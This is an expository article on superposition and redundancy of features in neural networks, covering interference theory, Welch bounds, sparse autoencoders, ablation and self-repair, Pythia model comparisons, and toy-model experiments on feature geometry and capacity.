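# Superposition and redundancy of concepts in small and large neural networks

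## What superposition and redundancy are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and transforms that list in stages to produce an output. A network uses superposition when it represents more properties of the input than the list has numbers, so that properties share the same numbers. It has redundancy when the same information or function is available from more than one part of the network. Redundancy uses up space that superposition saves, so researchers ask how the balance between them changes as networks grow.

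### Neurons, layers and directions

Each stage of a network is a layer, and each number in a layer's output is the activation of one neuron. A neuron typically multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most important such function here is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. Width, written m, is the number of neurons or dimensions in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. For each input, a layer's m activations form an activation vector, a point in m-dimensional space.

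Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. "Width" usually means the length of this vector. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then a block of ordinary neurons processes each token separately.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". A concept is a feature that people can name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space, known as the linear representation hypothesis. If a layer represents d features with values f₁ to f_d, and feature i has the direction w_i, then the activation vector is approximately

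$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

The familiar example comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen".

Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as GPT-2 small's representation of the days of the week around a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and whether a feature appears linear can depend on how one defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout of "black or white piece" was right only 62–75% of the time, while a readout of "my piece or yours" reached 99%. Superposition needs only the weak form to hold for the features under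 discussion.

### Superposition and interference

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If a layer represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, meaning that their dot product isn't zero. Suppose one reads feature i by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. The result is

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j$$

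The first term is the signal. The sum after it comes from other features that are active on the same input, and the error it causes is called interference. The next section covers the theory of how many features can fit before interference overwhelms the signal.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for superposition. The direction of each feature in a set must overlap with that of at least one other, and a single decoder, meaning one fixed procedure for recovering feature values from the activation vector, must recover every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition is needed because even randomly chosen directions overlap. A few overlapping features in a very wide layer could meet both conditions, but the usual sense of superposition also requires more features than dimensions.

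*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two on/off features in one dimension. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can then recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are on, when they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are on once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are. The method therefore depends on the features being sparse (active on only a small share of inputs) and on a nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. Elhage and colleagues describe a network of this kind as a noisy simulation of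 a much larger one that has a separate neuron for each feature.

Overlap can be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur together in passages of text, and found that related words ended up with overlapping directions that helped the decoder. For example, the presence of "December" raises the decoder's reading for "Christmas", which is often correct because the two words often occur together. A larger model therefore wouldn't necessarily do better by removing every overlap.

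### Why polysemantic neurons are weak evidence

Much of the interest in superposition began with the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research post, mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also reports an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of their neuron's variation.

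Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to exactly one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features and the dot product of the two directions is still zero. Neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating the axes back recovers the original values exactly.

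Training can produce such rotations even though an activation function like the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, somewhat favors features that line up with neurons. This effect can be weak, or the task can favor a different arrangement. The same post describes a network with four neurons that learns to approximate the product of two numbers, x and y. Its neurons fire when either number is large, so they look polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause. Counting polysemantic neurons in a small and a large model therefore can't show which has more superposition.

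### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation

The directions are known in advance in these worked examples, but researchers studying a trained network have to estimate them or use methods that don't require knowing them.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a named property, such as "this text is French", from a layer's activations. A sparse probe uses at most k neurons, which tests how concentrated the information is. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Probes can predict many properties even from the activations of randomly initialised networks.

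Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features that nobody has named beforehand. It is a second, wider network that learns to rebuild the activation vector from a few active units at a time, and each unit's direction is a candidate feature. Researchers choose the number of units, so it doesn't show how many features the original network has. Good scores also warrant some suspicion. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

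Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative such as its average, and measuring what changes. Unlike the other two, it tests whether the network depends on the component. Its weakness is that the rest of the network may behave differently once the component is ablated.

### Four kinds of redundancy

A feature can be spread over many neurons without being redundant. In the rotated layer, each feature involves both neurons, but neither neuron alone is enough to recover the values of both features on every input, so this distributed representation has no spare copy. Redundancy requires that something survive when part of the network is lost, and researchers have used the word for at least four different things.

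The most literal kind of redundancy is duplicate neurons. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. When the layer was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. The duplication is between whole groups, so individual neurons don't need exact copies. In one network with 512 neurons in that layer, about 100 chosen at random were enough to classify the training images almost perfectly, with no retraining. Keeping more neurons still reduced errors on new images, at the same rate that averaging repeated measurements reduces measurement error.

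A layer can also spread its information so evenly that many different subsets of its neurons are enough for a task, whether or not the layer contains copies. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, picked a random 20% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, and fitted a new linear classifier to them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier came within 5% of the accuracy that the full layer allowed. They attribute this to the layer's activations varying mainly along a modest number of directions, which any large enough set of neurons picks up. How redundant the layer looks depends heavily on the task. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, they could discard 90% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for a set of flower photographs with 102 classes.

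Backup components are harder to spot, because they may do almost nothing until something else fails. In the standard example, GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Much of the signal for the right name comes from three attention heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This compensation is called self-repair, a change in the remaining components that offsets part of the loss. Because of it, ablating one component at a time can make both the main heads and their backups look unimportant. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring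 individual components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

Finally, whole layers can do similar work. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguishes several tests of this similarity: copying one layer's weights into another's place, exchanging the positions of two layers, deleting a layer, or averaging the weights of two. These tests can disagree, and two layers can produce similar activations without being able to replace one another. In the language model Qwen3-8B, deleting the layer that seemed most expendable based on activation similarity raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9.6%. Deleting the layer selected by the exchange test raised it by 2.5%.

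### What counts as a larger network

"Larger" can mean wider, deeper, or having more parameters. Large models have often been trained on more tokens as well. Comparing two unrelated models can't separate the effects of these differences from the effects of different data, so researchers prefer families of models that are as similar as possible apart from size.

The most useful model family for this subject is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research of this kind. They trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and saved 154 versions of every model so that researchers can follow features through training.

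| Model (parameters) | Layers | Width | Training tokens per parameter (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 4,300 |
| 160 million | 12 | 768 | 1,900 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 730 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 300 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 210 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 110 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 43 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 25 |

Even in this comparison, several things change at once. Width and depth mostly rise together, and the learning rate (the size of the steps in training) falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Because all the models train on the same number of tokens, the small ones also get far more training per parameter. The models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters come closest to a test of width alone, since they have the same number of layers and attention heads. The 1.0 and 1.4 billion models have the same width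 but differ in depth.

The same intervention can also have different effects in models of different sizes. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied self-repair in six Pythia models and found that removing the ten most important attention heads for a task damaged each model by a different amount. They compared the models at equal damage rather than at an equal number of removed heads.

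### What a larger model could do with the extra room

If a network gets wider and nothing else changes, it could use the added dimensions in three ways. It could represent the same features with less overlap, and so less interference. It could learn features that the smaller network left out, in which case the overlap might stay the same or get worse. Or it could store more copies of the features it already had, which would make it harder to damage without adding new features. It could also do some of each, perhaps in different layers.

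There is evidence for more than one of these. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added novel tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their activations held more of the tasks' features. The larger models also showed less interference between tasks, but interference here means training updates that undo one another, not the error in reading a feature. Doimo and colleagues propose that as their image classifiers get wider, the added neurons first pick up new features and then, past a critical width, start to copy old ones. A language model has far more to learn than a classifier of ten kinds of photograph, so its critical width, if it has one, could be much larger.

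## Theory: how many features fit in a layer of a given width

The number of features a layer can hold depends on its width, how many features are active at once, and what kind of decoder reads them back. Even the smallest possible case shows the effects of the last two.

### Two features in one dimension

The earlier layer stores two on/off features in one dimension, along the directions +1 and −1. Its ReLU decoder fails only when both features are on, which gives a squared error of 1 per feature. If each feature is independently on with probability p, both are on with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2p².

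The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and drop the second. If the decoder always outputs zero for the dropped feature, the expected error is p, so sharing the dimension is better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a fiftyfold difference. The best constant output for the dropped feature is its average, p, which lowers the error to p(1 − p) and the break-even point to p = 1/3, but this makes almost no difference for sparse features.

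A short calculation shows why the best linear decoder can't get past half of each feature's variance. The two features have the same variance, v, so h = f₁ − f₂ has variance 2v, and the covariance of h with f₁ is v. The share of a feature's variance that the best linear prediction explains, written R², is the squared correlation:

$$R^2 = \frac{v^2}{v \cdot 2v} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The probability p has dropped out, so sparsity doesn't help.

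Adding a dimension and a feature creates a new problem. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with colours, representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If only red is present, the readings for green and blue are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and recovery is exact. If red and green are both present at full strength, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel, so white has the same activation vector as black and no decoder can tell them apart. This ambiguity disappears if every colour mixes at most two of the three primaries. Recovery therefore depends on which combinations of features occur, as well as on how well the directions are spread.

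### The least possible overlap

With thousands of features, we can no longer check arrangements by hand, but a lower limit on overlap applies to every arrangement. The proof is short, and *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) presents it geometrically.

Let G be the d × d table of dot products between the d directions, each of which has length 1. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a direction with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to d. The eigenvalues of G (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes) also add up to d. Because the directions lie in a space of m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero.

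The squares of all the entries in G have the same sum as the squares of its eigenvalues. When m numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, which here means d/m each. The sum of squares is then m(d/m)², or d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different features:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d \;=\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

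There are d(d − 1) terms in this sum, and the largest can't be smaller than the average. Taking a square root gives the Welch bound on the worst pair, named after Lloyd Welch, who published it in 1974:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

The small cases above meet this bound exactly. The bound is 1 for two features in one dimension and 1/2 for three features in two dimensions.

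If a layer of width 512, as in the smallest Pythia model, represents 50,000 features, at least one pair must overlap by 0.044 or more. At width 4,096, as in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the minimum is 0.015. The number of features hardly affects this bound once d is much larger than m, because the formula is then close to 1/√m. With a million features, the bound at width 512 is still 0.044.

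Overlap between pairs of features doesn't limit their number much either. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m. The difficulty is that many small overlaps add up when many features are active together.

### From overlap to readout noise

Random directions are a convenient benchmark. Their dot products average zero and have a typical size of 1/√m, which is close to the Welch bound when features far outnumber dimensions. Some of the overlaps are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the noise from k active features of strength 1 grows only as the square root of k:

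$$\text{readout noise} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

With 20 other features active, the noise is about 0.20 at width 512 and 0.07 at width 4,096, against a signal of 1. Suppose the decoder treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 1/2, and the noise follows a bell curve. At width 512, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so roughly 0.6% of absent features cross it by chance. Out of 50,000 features, that is about 285 false detections per input. At width 4,096, the threshold is more than seven standard deviations above zero, and false detections almost never occur.

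| 50,000 features, 20 active at a time | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Least possible overlap of the worst pair | 0.044 | 0.015 |
| Readout noise, random directions | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| False detections at a threshold of 1/2 | about 285 per input | about 1 per 50 million inputs |
| Average variance that the best linear decoder can explain | at most 1.0% | at most 8.2% |

The last row, which seems inconsistent with the one above it, follows from a limit that Shi and colleagues give for linear decoders. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even the best linear decoder leaves a total error of at least d − m times the variance of one feature. It can therefore explain at most a share m/d of the variance on average, which is the familiar 1/2 for two features in one dimension. The scores are so low because each feature is on for only 0.04% of inputs and so has a variance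 of about 0.0004, while the noise is present on every input. Even at width 4,096, the noise has a variance of about 0.005. Unlike a linear decoder, a threshold can remove the noise on nearly all of the inputs where the feature is off. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the next layer could detect almost perfectly.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, replaces the bell-curve approximation with a proof. If the directions are random and there is no other source of noise, a width of

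$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

is enough to keep every reading within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 active features out of 50,000, an error below 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to a width of about 2,600. The wider layer qualifies and the narrower one doesn't.

### Why the decoder matters

Vompa's guarantee holds for a typical input. It is much harder for one linear map to work on *every* input with at most k active features, because the interference won't cancel on some of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a width of order k² log d is enough to handle every such input, and that no design can be much narrower.

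For the first half of the result, if every overlap is below ε/k, then k of them add up to less than ε even when they all have the same sign. The largest overlap between random directions is roughly √(log d / m), and setting this equal to ε/k gives a width of order k² log d.

The second half has to rule out cleverer designs, including ones where the decoder reads a feature along a different direction from the one used to store it. Garg and colleagues start from the fact that if the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A counting argument then shows that such pairs are common enough for at least one feature to receive noticeable interference from 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction. An input on which exactly k of those are active produces a wrong reading, so the narrow layer fails. This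 argument gives a minimum width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k).

The linear map still fails in the worst case after adding a bias and a ReLU, even though the ReLU helped a lot in one dimension. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if some input without the feature gives a higher reading than some input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly. The ReLU does reduce the *average* error, because it removes noise on the many inputs where the noise is small.

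In sparse optimization, the decoder searches for a short list of active features that jointly explains the whole activation vector, instead of reading each feature separately. The standard version, basis pursuit, picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the vector. With suitable directions, such as random ones, this recovers every combination of k features exactly at a width of order k log(d/k). *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, gives a counting argument for why this width is enough in the on/off case. Each measurement that adds up a random selection of the features has at least an even chance of telling two given combinations apart, so the number of measurements needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, which is about k log(d/k).

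For k = 20 and d = 50,000, k² log d is about 4,300 and k log(d/k) is about 160, using natural logarithms. These figures leave out the constants, so a real layer shouldn't be expected to work at these widths. With the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof and an allowed error of 1/2, the linear guarantee needs about 69,000 dimensions, more than enough to give each of the 50,000 features its own. This worst-case guarantee is therefore useless at this scale, although a width of about 2,600 is enough for typical inputs.

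Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same split between typical and worst cases for a ReLU decoder with a bias. The decoder identifies the active features on almost all inputs if there are at most on the order of m/log d of them. For it to work on all inputs, there can be only about √m, even when the feature directions are spread as well as possible. So making a layer eight times wider allows eight times as many active features in the typical case but only 2.8 times as many in the worst case. Language models probably don't need to be right on every combination of features, so the typical case seems the better guide to their ordinary behaviour. The worst case matters more when someone chooses inputs to cause errors.

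It's less clear which decoder best describes a trained network. A single layer, like the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE), can only apply a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, but Vompa notes that a transformer can carry out an iterative search over several layers. If trained models do this, they could pack features more densely than a standard SAE can read. *The Persian Rug* (2024) also points out that a decoder limited to these two steps necessarily leaves some error in the feature values where sparse optimization can leave none.

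### Storing features and computing new ones

Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, which appears to need much more room than reading back features that a layer already holds. Theorists usually study the AND of two on/off features, which is on only when both inputs are on. An example is "this text is in French" AND "this text is about cooking".

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit by counting parameters. Suppose a network must output d′ different ANDs in a particular order. The same d′ ANDs can come in d′! orders, and each order is a different function. If one architecture is to be capable of all of them, its parameters have to specify which one it computes, and that takes about d′ log d′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has on the order of m² parameters. If each parameter holds a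 fixed number of bits, then m² must be at least of order d′ log d′. Turned around, the limit on the number of computed features is

$$d' = O\!\left(\frac{m^2}{\log m}\right)$$

Storing d′ features takes a width of order log d′ if only a few are active at a time, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. However, the layer can compute only about m² features. This limit on computation still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, provided that share is below half.

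Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit, with a width of order √d′ · log d′. For most ANDs, it uses a "channel", a small random set of neurons assigned to that AND that overlaps with other channels. Each of the two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the channel, and a bias subtracts 1. The total is 1 if both inputs are on, 0 if one is, and −1 if neither is, so the ReLU output is nonzero only when both are on. Averaging over the channel and rounding removes the interference from other channels. Inputs that feed many ANDs would create too much interference this way and must be handled separately.

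This construction assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required network size by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log d, and for k = 20, k·2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. The lower limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute *any* member of a large family of functions, and one particular function may need a much smaller network. Adler and Shavit present their result as a limit on how far a model can be compressed, but a trained language model is one particular function, and nobody has shown that what it computes meets the conditions of the proof.

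*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a different task, computing the AND of every pair of d inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To check whether A and B are both on, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If A and B are on, all of these neurons fire. If A and C are on instead, only the small fraction that are also connected to C fire. Because few inputs are active at once, few neurons fire by mistake, and the average stays close to zero when A and B are not both on.

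This design spreads each AND over many neurons and dedicates no neuron to a particular AND. When the d inputs are in superposition, the required width is about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors and holding fixed both the number of active inputs and the allowed error. If each input has its own dimension, the width grows more slowly, as a power of log d, but that power is large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs the formula's main term, log⁸ d, is about 25 billion. These results describe what happens as networks become extremely large and don't give estimates for real ones.

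The two papers' results are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other. A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Hänni and colleagues need a width of about √1,000, or 32, to compute the AND of every pair, while Adler and Shavit's lower limit for the same number of outputs is about √499,500, or 707. The counting argument behind that limit doesn't apply to "all pairs" because this is a single fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. Hänni and colleagues also leave the last step to whatever reads the layer, which needs a separate set of averaging weights for every pair, whereas Adler and Shavit's network has to deliver its outputs in a prescribed code that the next layer can use.

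Shi and colleagues argue that rounding makes any on/off reading with an error below 1/2 exact, so the gap can't be explained by one construction being approximate and the other exact. Repeated computation does change the result, because errors build up from layer to layer. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues insert layers that clean up the errors. This raises the network's width to about n^(2/3), where n is the number of features at each stage, and the guarantee now excludes a negligible fraction of inputs.

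Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable. This is one way a probe can succeed on an untrained network, and a reason to be careful with feature counts based on probes or SAEs.

### What this predicts for small and large layers

If the features and the number active at once stay the same, interference falls in proportion to 1/√m as the layer's width m increases. The average squared error falls as 1/m, a rate that also appears in explanations of why wider models have lower loss. A wider layer can instead have more features active at once with the same interference. At width 4,096, 160 active features produce interference of 0.20, the same as 20 do at width 512.

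How many more features a wider layer can hold depends on how often the new features are active. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that if the number active at once, k, stays fixed, capacity is exponential in m/k, where m is the width, in a limit where k is large and m is larger still. In that limit, making the layer eight times wider raises the number of features it can hold to the eighth power. But if each new feature is active as often as the old ones, k grows in proportion to the number of features, d, and so does the width that sparse optimization needs. Eight times the width then holds only about eight times the features. Larger models that mainly add rare features would be closer to the first case. For computed features, Adler and Shavit's limit rises about 48-fold between widths 512 and 4,096, while parameters per layer increase 64-fold.

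Details that could be ignored in an ordinary estimate matter in an exponential formula. In *The Ball and the Box*, setting the bias of a layer that computes ANDs to the midpoint instead of the best value reduces the number of features the layer can handle to the fourth root of what it would otherwise be, for example from 100 million to 100.

By the same arithmetic, a wide layer can lose many of its neurons and still work, even if no two of them are duplicates, as long as it hasn't filled its spare capacity with more features. Suppose the features of a 4,096-neuron layer have random directions, and half of the neurons are deleted. The remaining parts of the directions are random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so after rescaling, the noise from 20 active features rises only from 0.07 to 0.10. Deleting seven neurons out of eight raises it to 0.20, the same as in a layer built with 512 neurons.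 In this idealised setting, superposition and redundancy use the same spare capacity, so a network that uses more of it for one has less for the other.

These results show that good arrangements exist, but not that training finds them or how a trained network divides that margin, which is why researchers experiment with toy networks. The number of features is also an assumption in every calculation above, including the figure of 50,000. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who extracted about 12 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full number.

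Data may not have a definite number of features, because a larger dictionary of directions can often describe the same activations with fewer active at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the number is well defined. Suppose the activations are exact sums of at most K directions from a well-behaved dictionary, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Then any dictionary with even one direction fewer needs at least 2K directions to describe at least one input. Such a jump would be evidence that a proposed set of features is the right size, but the theorem doesn't predict that size for text or images.

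## Toy networks trained with too few dimensions

Toy networks are small enough to inspect, and researchers choose their features in advance. Later researchers have mostly copied or modified the toy network experiment by Elhage and colleagues.

### Storing 20 features in five dimensions

Each synthetic input to the toy networks is a list x of d numbers, one per feature. Each feature is active with probability p, taking a random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. Lowering p makes the features sparser.

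The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than d and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. It then rebuilds the list:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The weights are tied, meaning that both steps use the same matrix W, so the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it. The bias b has one entry per feature. A negative entry cancels small amounts of positive interference, and a positive entry can set the output for a dropped feature to that feature's average. Training minimises the average of

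$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs. In a real network, some features matter more to the task than others, and these weights stand in for that.

Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave the ReLU version 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was active on every input, it also kept only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the sharing gradually spread to the most important ones. Features that shared dimensions first formed antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions,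 and other shapes appeared at higher sparsity. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

As in the earlier two-feature example, an antipodal pair causes no error unless both of its features are active at once, which happens less often as p falls.

The break-even point for the two on/off features in that example changes once features vary in strength and importance. Suppose a layer has one dimension, feature A has importance 1, and feature B has importance I, which is at most 1. If the network stores only A and outputs B's average, the expected loss is B's importance times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is better when

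$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

Two equally important features should therefore share a dimension if each is active on fewer than 57% of inputs. If one is a tenth as important as the other, the limit drops to 16%. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it its own.

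### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The geometry is easiest to see when all features are equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 dimensions, and divided the number of dimensions by the number of features stored. Over a wide range of sparsity the answer stayed close to one half, because the features had formed antipodal pairs. Elsewhere they found a small set of other shapes:

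| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional layer holds many of these groups at right angles to one another, so features interfere only with others in their own group. Triangles and tetrahedra fit fewer features per dimension than pairs do, and pentagons fit more. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are at least partly a quirk of this network.

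As long as there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the network's width doubled the number of features it stored. Each feature still had the same fraction of a dimension, so the wider network was no less crowded. In this setting, sparsity rather than width determines how tightly features are packed.

### Capacity as a budget

Features in real data differ in importance, and then a wider layer can change which of them share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe this as spending a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

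$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. Capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps with w_i, and 0 if the network drops the feature. For the shapes in the table, it equals the number of dimensions per feature. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most its width, m.

The best allocation of this budget gives each increment of capacity to the feature where it lowers the loss most. Features that share dimensions therefore end up with the same marginal gain, meaning the same reduction in loss per additional unit of capacity. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal gain is still above that level when its capacity reaches 1, and gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below that level even at zero. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because if each increment lowered the loss more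 than the last, the best allocation would give each feature either a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the exact allocation for a toy network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to output the sum of v_i x_i² over all features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. The optimal capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa-3}$$

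with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Here λ acts as the price of capacity, and its value is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. The kurtosis, κ, measures how much a feature's variation comes from rare large values. The formula applies when κ is above 3, and at or below 3 no features share. If an active feature takes values spread evenly around zero, κ is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes worthwhile once p falls below 0.6.

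For example, with six features that are each active on 20% of inputs, κ = 9 and the rule becomes C = (4/3)(v/λ) − 1/3. The network gives a feature its own dimension if the feature's importance is at least λ, and drops the feature if its importance is at most λ/4. Solving for λ gives 8 at width 2 and 3.2 at width 4.

| Feature | Importance | Capacity at width 2 | Capacity at width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
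| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| F | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At width 2, B and C share a dimension. At width 4, each has its own, but D and E, which the narrower network dropped, now share one. A researcher who followed only A, B and C would wrongly conclude that the larger network had no superposition, because it now occurs among less important features. Comparisons of real models face the same problem, because the features researchers can name and test are probably among the more common and important ones.

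The two toy networks represent equally important features differently. In the squaring network, each of the d features gets m/d of a dimension, so doubling the width halves the crowding. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, the extra width goes to additional features and the crowding stays the same. Each result is correct for its own network, so there may be no rule that holds across tasks and activation functions.

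### Correlated features

The features discussed so far were independent, but real features rarely are. An image that contains fur, for example, is likely to contain ears and eyes too. Elhage and colleagues found that when their network had enough room, it gave features that occur together directions at right angles to each other. With less room, it gave them similar directions, so the presence of one raised the reading of the other. With even less, it stored only the sum of two features along a single direction and lost the difference between them. Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, where their overlap does little harm.

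Prieto and colleagues show why the helpful overlap between words such as "December" and "Christmas" also uses a narrow layer efficiently. If thousands of features mostly rise and fall together in a few patterns, a layer needs only enough dimensions to represent those patterns. Each feature's direction then reflects the patterns it belongs to.

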